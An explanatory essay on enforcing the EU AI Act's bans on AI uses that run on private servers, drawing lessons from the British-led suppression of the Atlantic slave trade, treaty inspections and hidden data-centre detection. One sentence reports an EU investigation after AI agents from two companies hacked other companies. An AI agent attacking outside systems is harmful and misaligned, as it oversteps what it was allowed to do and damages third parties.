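# Enforcing bans on AI uses that run on private computers, with lessons from the suppression of the slave trade

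## Bans on AI uses, and why the slave trade is a useful comparison

A ban on an AI use forbids a particular application of AI, whatever program or computer is used. The main example is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. Since February 2025, it has banned employers from using AI to read their workers' emotions, among other uses. Such a ban is much easier to write than to enforce, because a company can break it on a computer in its own office, or on one it rents in another country, without doing anything an inspector would notice from the street.

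Governments have faced a similar problem before. From 1807, Britain and eventually most of the Atlantic world tried to stop a profitable trade in enslaved people that private merchants carried on at sea, under many flags and mostly out of sight. Suppressing the trade took about sixty years. Historians know a good deal about what each method of enforcement achieved, so we can ask whether each would work against banned AI uses on private computers. We are comparing only methods of enforcement, not the harm of any AI system with the harm of the slave trade.

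### Banning a use and limiting a model

An AI model is a large file of numbers. A developer produces it by training, which means running a program over enormous quantities of data. Training the biggest models takes thousands of chips and weeks or months. Running the finished model to get an output, such as a sentence, a picture or a score, is called inference. It needs far less equipment, and a small model runs on one office computer. Some developers keep their models on their own machines and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

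The AI Act assigns duties to people and companies by role. A provider supplies an AI system, which is a model and the software around it. A deployer uses the system on people or in a business. If a hospital buys a diagnostic program, the hospital is the deployer and the program's maker is the provider. A company that builds a tool for its own staff can be both.

A government worried about very powerful AI might limit the training of large models. The AI Act does not limit training, but it does subject large models to supervision. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, take on extra duties once a model reaches a set level of capability. Few companies train such models, and they need buildings full of chips to do it, so a regulator at least knows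 where to look.

A ban on a use offers no such landmark. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum stresses in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that Article 5 prohibits practices rather than the technology itself. *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, from Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), describes the bans as covering specific situations in which someone uses an otherwise lawful system for a forbidden purpose. The chips are therefore legal, and the model usually is too, so a violation depends on what someone does with them, to whom, and in what setting.

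### What the EU forbids

Eight practices have been illegal since 2 February 2025. In the order of Article 5(1), with the Act's own letters, they are:

- (a) manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause serious harm;
- (b) exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, with the same result;
- (c) social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them badly because of the rating, without justification;
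- (d) predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
- (e) building facial recognition databases by collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- (f) inferring people's emotions at work or in education;
- (g) sorting people by biometric data, such as their faces, to deduce things like race, religion or sexual orientation;
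- (h) identifying people at a distance and in real time in public places for law enforcement, outside a few narrow exceptions.

The European Parliament and Council added two more bans in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One covers systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026.

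Most of the bans apply separately to placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service, and using it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, "putting into service" covers tools that a company develops only for its own use. The Future of Privacy Forum points out a tension between this interpretation and the clause that exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. A company under suspicion could argue that its tool was still in development, but the argument would be weak if the tool was already scoring real employees, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

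The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. The EU also still allows the export of AI systems that it prohibits at home, a gap that EDRi criticised in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026).

### Who enforces the bans, and since when

For their first eighteen months, the bans had no working enforcement. In May 2026, the European Commission wrote in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that member states were still designating their authorities. Member states told the Commission that they had too little practical experience and too few concrete cases to judge whether the bans worked. August 2025 was the deadline for naming the authorities, though some guides, including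 the Future of Privacy Forum's, give it as the start of enforcement. The Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms the August 2026 date.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, along with systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities cover the rest. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can act against a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group. An ordinary business that runs another company's model on its own equipment therefore answers to a national authority. As a result, national authorities, which were the slowest part of the system to take shape, are responsible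 for most of the violations that are hardest to detect.

The extent of the delay depends on what is counted. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, Marcelin found that eight of the 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points. The European Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of those eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption, and had no entry for Germany or France. The list probably understates readiness a little, since it also omitted Denmark, whose parliament had passed its national law on 8 May 2025. Denmark was the first in the Union to do so, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. In a count from 17 June 2026, the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu listed nine states as having designated both kinds of authority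 that the Act requires, twelve as having done so in part and six as having designated none. Designating both is a stricter test than naming a contact point, so comparing the eight states with the nine does not measure progress.

Countries also divide enforcement differently. In Denmark, the Agency for Digital Government oversees emotion recognition, while the data protection authority oversees crime prediction and biometric sorting. Ireland's draft law would make the Workplace Relations Commission, an employment body, responsible for overseeing emotion recognition at work.

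National authorities and the AI Office have considerable powers on paper, but these help only when an inspector already knows whom to investigate. National authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, although the European Parliament and Council limited the right of entry to premises "located in the Union" and left room for national judges to authorise inspections.

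There have been few actual cases. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the Danish agency had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers that conduct. The investigation does not concern a banned use, and identifying the companies presumably took no effort, since they are two of the best-known AI companies in the world.

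### Emotion recognition on a company's own server

Suppose an obscure telemarketing company has two hundred sales agents. A manager downloads an open-weight speech model, installs it on a server in the building and connects it to recordings of the agents' calls. Every evening the server scores how irritated or bored each agent sounded, and supervisors use the scores when assigning shifts. This plainly violates the ban. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page guide from the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, applies the ban to any system that infers emotions at work from biometric data such as a voice or a facial expression.

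Probably only a few supervisors and whoever set the machine up would know about it. The model's maker published a file and cannot see what people do with their copies. The recordings were already in the building, so no new data has to cross the internet, and one more server adds little to an office's electricity bill. Customers hear an ordinary sales call, and the agents may never learn that the scores exist. If the company had sent its recordings to a commercial AI service instead, the service's operator might have kept logs and noticed the use. Running an open-weight model on private compute (computers that a private party owns or rents and that the public cannot inspect) removes that chance of detection too.

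Even an inspector with access to the server would have to look carefully to tell a legal use from a banned one. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's Danish guide, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*, does not count tiredness or pain as emotions, so software that detects fatigue from audio is outside the ban. The guide also explains that the law exempts systems with medical or safety purposes. The same model could produce a fatigue score and an irritation score from the same recordings on the same machine, and only the irritation score would be illegal.

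### The campaign against the slave trade, 1807 to the 1860s

In the first decade of the nineteenth century an estimated 609,000 enslaved people arrived in the Americas, on ships from the United States and all the seafaring nations of Europe. By the late 1860s the figure was a few hundred a year. The legal scholar Martinez, in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, traces how law and naval force combined to bring it down. The main dates are these:

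| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1794 | The United States forbids the fitting-out of slave ships in its ports. |
| 1806 | Britain bars its subjects from slave trading with France, its allies and their colonies. Abolitionists present the law as a war measure. |
| 1807 | In March both Britain and the United States ban the slave trade. The British ban takes full effect on 1 May, the American one in 1808. |
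| 1807–1814 | During the Napoleonic Wars the British navy uses its wartime right to search ships against slavers, including foreign ones. |
| 1817 | Britain begins to sign treaties that set up mixed commissions, courts with judges from two states. |
| 1833 | Britain abolishes slavery itself in its colonies. |
| Early 1840s | More than twenty nations, among them every Atlantic maritime power, have by now signed treaties against the trade. |
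| 1840s | At the height of the effort, between a sixth and a quarter of the Royal Navy's ships take part in antislavery patrols. |
| 1850 | Brazil passes the law that ends large-scale imports there. |
| 1862 | The United States agrees by treaty to let British warships search American merchant ships. |
| Late 1860s | The Atlantic trade all but ends. |
| 1871 | The system of treaty courts comes to an end. |

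The mixed commissions heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people. In their busiest years they may have dealt with one in every five or six ships in the transatlantic trade. Martinez cites an estimate that the whole campaign cost Britain nearly two percent of national income a year from 1807 to 1867. That estimate includes lost trade and higher sugar prices as well as ships and diplomacy, so the patrols account for only part of it.

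It is unclear how much the patrols and courts contributed to ending the slave trade. Martinez finds it hard to separate their effect from that of economic and political change, and writes that the trade was finally suppressed when attitudes in the trading countries shifted and their governments began to enforce their own laws. The United States enforced its ban unevenly. Within a decade of the ban, it had effectively stopped slave imports into its own territory, but it spent very little on policing American-flagged ships on the high seas.

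### Likenesses and differences

The British ban of 1807 was also a ban on a use. It outlawed the slave trade, but slavery stayed legal in the British colonies for another quarter of a century. Ships and trade with Africa were also legal, and the same vessel could carry ordinary goods on one voyage and captives on the next. Naval officers had to work out how a ship was being used, much as an inspector has to do with a server.

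The people breaking the law were private merchants who traded for profit and could choose which country's flag to sail under. Britain quickly saw that its own ban would only move the trade to foreign ships if other countries kept trading. British planters in the Caribbean had been the fiercest opponents of the 1807 law, but they then supported suppressing other countries' trade, because their foreign rivals could still buy enslaved people when they no longer could. A European company that gives up a profitable AI use has the same reason to want its foreign competitors under the same rule. Much of the illegal trade also took place where no official was present, on the African coast and in the open Atlantic, just as a banned AI use might now run in a locked server room.

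The two cases also differ, mostly in ways that make enforcement harder today. A slave ship was large, took weeks to cross an ocean, and carried people whose presence was the evidence. Capturing it stopped the crime and could free the victims. The owner of banned software can copy it in minutes or delete it before an inspector gets in, and seizing one server leaves the copies untouched. A seizure also undoes nothing for the two hundred sales agents whose scores the supervisors have already read.

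Britain also began from a stronger position than any AI regulator. Its ships had carried 52 percent of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, so it could drive out the largest single group of carriers by disciplining its own merchants. The EU has no comparable control over the makers of AI models; both companies in the AI Office's reported investigation are American. Enforcement against the slave trade is also easier to measure, because historians have reconstructed enough voyages to estimate what share of them ended in court. Nobody has a count of banned AI uses, so a regulator with ten successful cases cannot tell whether it has caught most offenders or hardly any.

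### The five steps of enforcement

To enforce any ban, an enforcer has to find the violation, gain access to it, establish whose law applies, prove what happened and punish someone. An early British case shows all five steps. In 1808 a British warship on patrol found the *Amedie*, an American ship carrying 105 captives from Africa to Cuba. The navy could claim a right to search neutral vessels because Britain was at war with France. Establishing whose law applied was difficult, and the judges in London conceded that "we cannot legislate for other countries". They instead presumed the trade unlawful and placed "the whole burden of proof" on the owner to show that American law allowed the voyage. The owner could not, since the United States had also banned the trade. The captives on board proved what the ship was doing. As punishment, the court upheld the ship's condemnation, which meant that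 the owner forfeited it. Martinez dates the ruling to 1810.

An offender escapes if enforcement fails at any one step, so modest failure rates compound quickly. If an enforcer succeeds in 80% of the cases that reach each of the five steps, it will punish about a third of violations (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If it succeeds in half of them, it will punish one in 32. Improving a single step can therefore help less than expected, and a very heavy penalty at the end does nothing about the cases that dropped out earlier.

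The difficulties are different for the telemarketing company. If the company and its server are both in Denmark, it is clear whose law applies, and the Danish agency has authority over the offence. Punishment could be severe, with fines of up to 35 million euros or seven percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Proof is harder, because the inspector must show that the scores measure emotion and not fatigue, and that the company had no medical or safety purpose. If the server is outside the EU, access is also a serious obstacle. But the agency first has to find this company among all the other telemarketers, and from the outside it looks like the ones that obey the law.

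## Searching by treaty

If the telemarketing company rents a server in another country, the Danish agency has no right to enter the building, however good its reasons. Britain faced the same problem at sea when the Napoleonic Wars ended, and overcame it in part by persuading other governments, one at a time, to let its navy search their ships.

### Why Britain needed permission

The wartime right that Britain had used against the *Amedie* lapsed when the war ended. The test case was a French slave ship, *Le Louis*, which the navy seized in 1816 and a British court in Sierra Leone condemned. In December 1817 the judge Sir William Scott reversed the decision on appeal. As Martinez explains, Scott accepted that French law banned the slave trade, but he ruled that in peacetime a warship could search a foreign merchant ship only if the ship was a pirate or a treaty with its government allowed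 the search. Slave trading did not count as piracy under the general law of nations, and France had promised in 1815 to ban the trade without agreeing to any searches. Brito (2023), in *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*, a legal history of Britain's treaty with Brazil, quotes Scott's view that a nation may not assume new rights "merely because she means to apply them to a laudable purpose".

Britain therefore needed other countries' consent, and it paid for some of it. France turned down both cash and an island in the West Indies. Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands signed treaties in 1817 and 1818. Spain received £400,000, and Portugal received £300,000 that Britain had promised in an earlier treaty but never paid. Each treaty set up mixed commissions and gave both navies a right of search, which let them stop and examine the other country's merchant ships on suspicion of slaving.

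In 1818 a member of Parliament asked why British courts could not judge the captured ships, as they had in wartime. Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, answered that foreign states would not submit to British courts in peacetime. The Attorney General added that Britain would hardly want a Portuguese court to judge British ships. The two sides agreed to share a court because neither would trust the other's judges.

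### One capture, step by step

The rules differed from treaty to treaty and grew longer over time. Brito describes the forms that naval officers filled in under the first treaties. pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade* reproduces the full text of a later one, Britain's 1841 treaty with Ecuador.

A warship could search only if it carried special written instructions, and under the Ecuador treaty the two governments told each other which ships had them. The captain needed reasonable grounds to suspect the particular ship. He also had to know his exact position. The first treaty with Portugal banned the trade only north of the equator, so he could not detain a Portuguese ship south of it unless the chase had begun north of it. In most places, he also could not search within cannon-shot of the shore, about three miles.

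An officer ranked lieutenant or higher then went aboard, with orders to search "in the most mild manner". Under the Ecuador treaty, he showed the master his authority and gave him a signed certificate stating his rank, the name of his ship and the purpose of the search. If he found nothing wrong, he recorded the visit in the merchant ship's log and let it sail on. The navy's instructions of 1844 also told him to ask whether the master had any complaints and to write them down. Those instructions were 556 pages long, compared with 24 pages for the guidance of 1819, because officers by then had to apply agreements with 27 nations.

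If the officer found captives, he filled in a form on the state of the ship, its provisions and the number of people aboard, healthy and sick. He listed the papers he took and gave the master a copy of the list. A small prize crew from the warship then sailed the captured vessel to a mixed commission. The captives normally stayed on board, and Brito shows that the Portuguese treaty openly justified this on commercial grounds, since the owner could more easily get them back if the court ruled for him. Many died waiting. In the second half of 1838, the British and Portuguese court in Sierra Leone judged ten ships, and between two and thirty-one captives had died on each after capture.

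At the court, the captor swore a statement about the seizure. The registrar put a standard list of written questions to witnesses from both ships, including who owned the vessel, where it had been, and whether anyone had destroyed papers. The court also notified anyone with a claim to the ship, and a representative argued for each side. The judges usually worked from the written record and seldom heard from the captives, who had no standing in the case.

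One judge from each country decided whether the seizure was lawful. If they disagreed, they drew lots to choose one of two arbitrators, again one from each country, to cast the deciding vote. Nobody could appeal. The judges were meant to rule within twenty days, but cases took anything from a few days to several months. The courts in Sierra Leone were the quickest.

When the court condemned a ship, officials auctioned it and the two governments divided the proceeds. Britain used its share to reward the crew that had captured the ship. Slave traders sometimes bought the ships back, so later treaties, including the one with Ecuador, required the authorities to break them up and sell the pieces. The court could not punish the slaver's crew, but at best could send them home for trial.

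When the court released a ship, the owner could claim for damage, lost freight and delay. The Ecuador treaty fixed the rate for delay, starting at £5 a day for a vessel of 100 to 120 tons, and added five percent annual interest on the award until the captor's government paid. The earlier treaty with Portugal also put a price on captives the owner had lost. The captor was personally liable for an unlawful seizure, but his government usually paid some or all of what he owed.

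That liability made officers careful, sometimes more careful than the British government would have liked. In 1826 Commodore Bullen, a British commander off West Africa, sent in for trial a Brazilian vessel that carried papers for 550 slaves but had not yet loaded any. The treaty then allowed seizure only with captives aboard, so he expected to lose the case. He reported that he was blockading seven similar ships at Whydah, a slaving port, but did not dare seize them until the court had ruled, because of "the immense personal risk I should incur".

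### How the courts decided

Martinez took these results from a database of known slave voyages. The percentages follow from the counts.

| Court | Ships condemned | Ships released | Share condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 484 | 29 | 94% |
| Havana | 48 | 7 | 87% |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Loanda (Angola) | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The figures in the table's smaller rows are approximate. The table lists 55 cases at Havana and 39 at Rio, while an older count, which Martinez also cites, lists 50 and 44. By either count, the courts condemned about nine ships in ten, and four-fifths of all cases were heard in Sierra Leone, which the British governed.

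A high rate of condemnation could mean that captains brought in only strong cases, which the threat of personal liability must have encouraged. It could also mean that the bench was weighted toward condemnation. The British and Brazilian court in Sierra Leone heard 109 cases, but a Brazilian judge was present for only 28 of them. British judges decided the other 81 alone. The two judges agreed in 18 of the 28 cases they heard together. In the other ten, the British judge voted to condemn and the Brazilian judge to acquit, and the arbitrator always sided with the judge from his own country.

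So when the judges disagreed, the drawing of lots decided the case. If they had disagreed at the same rate in all 109 cases, about 39 would have gone to an arbitrator, and roughly half of those ships would have gone free. This is only a rough estimate of the vacant seat's effect, because the disputes were concentrated among ships fitted out for slaving but with no captives aboard. Brazil had refused to amend its treaty to cover such ships, and Martinez thinks the Brazilian judges probably had the better legal argument.

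Seats on the mixed courts were empty partly because tropical disease killed so many of the judges. Britain filled its vacancies at once with local colonial officials, while other governments took months or years. *The Mixed Commissions for the Suppression of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (Bethell, 1966) lists four gaps in Brazil's attendance between 1836 and 1844, the longest of more than three years. As early as 1819, Britain had told its judges to proceed without absent colleagues. The Ecuador treaty made this practice a rule. Until Ecuador appointed someone, the British judge and arbitrator could sit alone with full authority, and Britain would pay for both courts.

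The judges also lacked independence in the modern sense. The Foreign Office told the British judges how to interpret the treaties, corrected their decisions and once reprimanded them for failing to use black ink. The other judges took instructions from their own governments, and two Portuguese judges at Loanda in the 1840s were notorious for trading in slaves themselves. Arbitrators occasionally voted against their own side, as a British one did at Rio in 1840, but the usual pattern of favouring it lasted to the end. The last ship to come before any mixed commission was the Portuguese *Dahomey*, in 1866, and Bethell records that the court acquitted it after Portuguese arbitration.

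### What happened to the people freed

The captives on a condemned ship received certificates of freedom, and the registrar wrote down their names, ages and identifying marks. Martinez puts the number freed at about 65,000 in Sierra Leone, 10,000 at Havana and 3,000 at Rio. Brito, citing later research, gives a similar figure for Sierra Leone but higher ones for Havana (14,216) and Rio (6,528).

These people owed their freedom to a lawful search, not to any right of their own. *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition* (Haslam, 2016) follows four cases in which that distinction mattered. In the worst of them, a British warship caught the *Maria da Gloria* outside Rio harbour in November 1833 with more than 400 captives, at least half of them young children. The court at Rio decided that the ship was Portuguese and declined to hear the case, so the prize crew sailed it to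 Sierra Leone. The voyage took 46 days, and 78 captives died before the ship arrived. The court there ruled that the voyage was illegal, but so was the seizure, because it had taken place south of the equator. It gave the ship and the survivors back to the owner's crew, who carried 240 people across the Atlantic again and left behind 64 who were too sick to travel.

The captives on another ship, the *Activo*, avoided this by rescuing themselves. A British warship had seized the ship on the wrong side of the equator in 1826. While the captives waited in harbour at Sierra Leone, short of food and afraid that the court would not free them, they rose up and escaped to shore. The court ordered their return to the owner, but the colony's acting governor refused to hand them over.

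Freed people had only limited freedom. Under the rules attached to the Portuguese treaty, the local government received them and was to employ them "as servants or free labourers". Those in Sierra Leone could become apprentices in the West Indies, join the army's black regiments or farm a quarter of an acre. Slavers kidnapped some of them again despite their certificates. Until 1853 it was unclear whether they were British subjects.

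People the courts freed in Cuba and Brazil fared worse, because slavery was still legal there and the governments that took charge of them wanted their labour. Officials in Havana hired them out to private masters and kept renewing the terms. Brazil bound them to fourteen years of service, held many for longer, and released the last only in 1864. Bethell mentions a long dispute over their condition. British negotiators eventually changed the rule. Under the Ecuador treaty, freed people went to the government whose ship had made the capture, and the other government could demand reports on how they were living. If freed people came into Ecuador's care, its officials had to keep a register and report to the court every six months.

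### Inspection in proposed AI agreements

Researchers have designed several inspection systems for AI, but mostly for a different purpose, which is to let countries check that nobody is secretly training a very powerful model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an early survey by Wasil and colleagues, sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the suspected country. Satellite pictures need none, but inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need that country's approval, as searches of foreign ships did under *Le Louis*. Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), add that governments might refuse to sign an agreement unless they can tell whether the others are keeping it.

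The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Groups of chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a standard high-end AI chip, would be monitored.

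Such proposals share several provisions. Governments declare the sites where large numbers of chips operate. Inspectors visit those sites and stay permanently at the most important ones. A government that suspects an undeclared site in another country can request a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice. An international body hears the disputes that follow.

The obvious weakness of treaty inspections against banned uses is that these uses can run on very little hardware. The telemarketing company's server might contain a single chip, so its owner would have nothing to declare and no inspector would be stationed nearby. Only a challenge inspection would reach it, and somebody would need a reason to request one.

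The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The convention's executive council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years in force, whereas naval officers regularly used the right of search. One reason may be that a government that demands a chemical inspection suggests that another government is lying about its weapons, while an officer who boarded a schooner accused only its owner. An inspection for a banned AI use would usually target a company, so it would probably be easier to request than a chemical one.

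### Trade secrets and the right to refuse entry

Inspectors could steal more secrets from a data centre than a lieutenant could by looking into a merchant ship's hold. The data centre may hold a model that cost a fortune to train and the private files of thousands of customers, and its owner will object to inspection on those grounds.

Arms control offers two ways to deal with this. The first is to let inspectors in but limit what they see, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The host can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, remove unrelated papers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. It must then make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. The second is to keep inspectors outside and let them check what passes through the gate. Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles,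 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked what came out but had no right to walk round the production floor.

An inspection for a banned AI use could borrow from both. The inspector needs only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a company's program scored its workers' emotions last month, and not a copy of the model. The data centre's own staff could operate the machine while the inspector watched. They could open only one customer's records and run a test that both sides had agreed on in advance. The inspector would leave with the result and a signed record of the visit, while the recordings and the model stayed in the building. This works less well for software than for chemicals, because a chemical factory can let inspectors test the residue on a pipe without revealing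 its process, whereas the file that holds a software company's secret may also be the evidence. Technical checks on what a chip has been computing might reduce this problem, if they prove reliable.

The owner may also have a legal right to refuse. A government's signature on a treaty was enough to let foreign officers board its citizens' ships, but a company can often invoke its own country's constitution against an inspection that its government has accepted. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner objects, although they can get one on weaker evidence than the police would need. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it set a stricter rule for challenge inspections, requiring officials to obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause if the owner withholds consent. The European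 Court of Human Rights held in *Colas Est v. France* (2002) that the right to respect for one's home can extend to business premises.

Treaty inspections would still be possible under these rules, but a foreign regulator would need enough evidence about a particular company to satisfy a local judge. A government could avoid some legal disputes by making consent to inspection a condition of running a large data centre, but it could hardly impose that condition on every office with a computer.

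### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Two American AI companies have recently given outsiders internal access without a treaty. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have much the same access as its employees. The company likened them to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. It cannot block METR's reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

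OpenAI described its own scheme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It spread the work among four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and agreed a scope with each. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic's terms for METR look somewhat stronger on publication, since a delay can matter a great deal when companies release new models every few weeks. OpenAI's scheme has the advantage that four organisations are less likely than one to miss a problem.

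The comparison with bank examiners makes both arrangements sound stronger than they are. A bank examiner works for a government and has legal powers, while these evaluators are present because the company agreed to have them. They also wouldn't come across our telemarketing company, because they study the AI developer's own models and conduct, and the telemarketer is running someone else's open-weight model on a server that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has heard of.

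The schemes could still help anyone who wants to negotiate inspections. Companies' main objection will be that outsiders cannot work near valuable models without leaking something. If METR's staff spend a year or two inside Anthropic without a serious leak, that objection will be harder to defend. A leak would strengthen the objection, probably by more than a clean record would weaken it.

### Applying the treaty model to banned uses

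Reciprocity helped make the right of search acceptable, even though British ships made the vast majority of the captures. A similar treaty for AI would first need a shared ban. Spain and Portugal let Britain search their ships for a trade they had at least partly outlawed themselves, and Britain could not lawfully detain Portuguese ships where Portugal still permitted the trade. The United States has no general federal ban on reading workers' emotions, so it has no reason to admit European inspectors to look for it. A treaty covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material would be a more promising start, because many countries already criminalize the material.

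The requirement of reasonable suspicion would carry over too, since constitutional law in many countries would demand something like it anyway. But it would restrict AI inspectors more than it restricted the navy. A lookout could see a ship loitering off the slaving coast and judge that it was worth stopping. Inspectors can't tell by looking at a server whether it is worth inspecting, so they couldn't use a right to inspect until a worker, a customer or a document gave them grounds for suspicion.

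The slave-trade treaties required judges to rule quickly because people were dying in the harbour. With software, the urgent task is to save the evidence before anyone deletes it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host country gets at least twelve hours' notice before inspectors arrive, and then has up to 108 hours after their arrival before it must let them into the site. Chemical residues can outlast such a delay, but a company could erase its scoring program in minutes. A workable AI treaty would let the host country order a data centre to preserve a copy of the rented server's contents immediately, and leave the argument about access for later. This would help only with rented machines, because a company that keeps the server in its own office would receive the order itself.

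The mixed commission is worth copying, but with a tie-breaker from a third country. Having one judge from each country gave both governments a reason to accept the results. When the judges disagreed, though, the outcome could depend on which country's arbitrator was drawn by lot, and a neutral tie-breaker would be an easy improvement. Both governments would also need to keep their seats filled, or agree in advance on who decides when a seat is empty.

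Compensation for mistakes would reassure companies, provided that the government that asked for the inspection pays it. Officers who are liable themselves become cautious, as Bullen did. Lost computing time would be cheap to cover. If a chip rents for two dollars an hour, stopping a hundred of them for a day costs $4,800, and a table of fixed daily rates like the one in the Ecuador treaty would be enough to settle claims. A leaked model would be harder to compensate for, because nobody can return it the way a court could return a ship, and the owner might claim more than any inspectorate could pay. This is a strong argument for inspections so narrow that the inspector never handles the model.

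Unlike the old treaties, new ones should protect victims even when a search is improper. The people on the *Maria da Gloria* went back into slavery because a naval officer captured the ship on the wrong side of a line. If an inspector reaches the telemarketing company's server without proper authority, the company might deserve compensation and might even escape a fine. The regulator should still be able to order it to stop scoring its two hundred sales agents and to delete the scores.

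## Finding hidden computing capacity

Inspectors with a right of entry still need to know which building to enter. The Royal Navy knew where to look because slavers gathered at known ports on the African coast, so an officer such as Bullen could wait off Whydah and count the ships. Very large computing sites are also conspicuous, and researchers who want to limit the training of powerful AI models have worked out how to find them. Their methods work well for a site with ten thousand chips but badly for one with a hundred, and many banned uses would need fewer than a hundred.

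### What reveals a data centre

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A building full of computers therefore needs a lot of cooling equipment, and much of it stands outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. The electricity company knows how much power the site draws. The builder may have needed permits, the chip seller has a record of the sale, and people who work there may talk.

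The research group Epoch AI combines such clues to map the biggest AI data centres. Its entry *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has the computing capacity of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate draws on satellite images of the site and its cooling equipment, regulatory filings, and the types of chip that Google had available. Epoch AI could only speculate about who uses the site.

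The map also has gaps. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's researchers acknowledging that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases. They add that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of AI computing.

### How small a site can be and still be found

The most useful study of this question comes from Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. They examined eight proposals for controlling advanced AI, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. All such agreements, they argue, have to solve three sub-problems:

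- **Preventing escape from the control regime.** Supervised sites must not break the rules. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic can all help, and as a last resort somebody can switch the site off.
- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition.** Every new chip must go to a supervised site.
- **Detecting hidden capacity.** Somebody has to find the existing chips that nobody has declared.

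The authors then asked how each task changes as violations need less computing power. Supervising known sites and following new chips both become more expensive, but they still work at any size because inspectors can watch each chip individually. Detecting hidden sites stops working below a certain size, and it is also one of the two tasks that the eight proposals cover less.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes, counting about one kilowatt for each H100 and its supporting equipment:

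| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Ordinary sites that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few from the air; smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines in electricity records |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Standard air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses |

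The largest of these sites, with ten thousand H100s, stands out because it fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling normally found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. By contrast, a site with a hundred H100s fits in a shipping container and uses a type of air conditioner found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

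Electricity records also become less useful for finding data centres as the sites get smaller. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, so an investigator could check them one by one, along with the factories and mines that have the same pattern. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 100 kilowatts, and they share this pattern with a far larger number of cold stores, telephone exchanges and other businesses that run around the clock.

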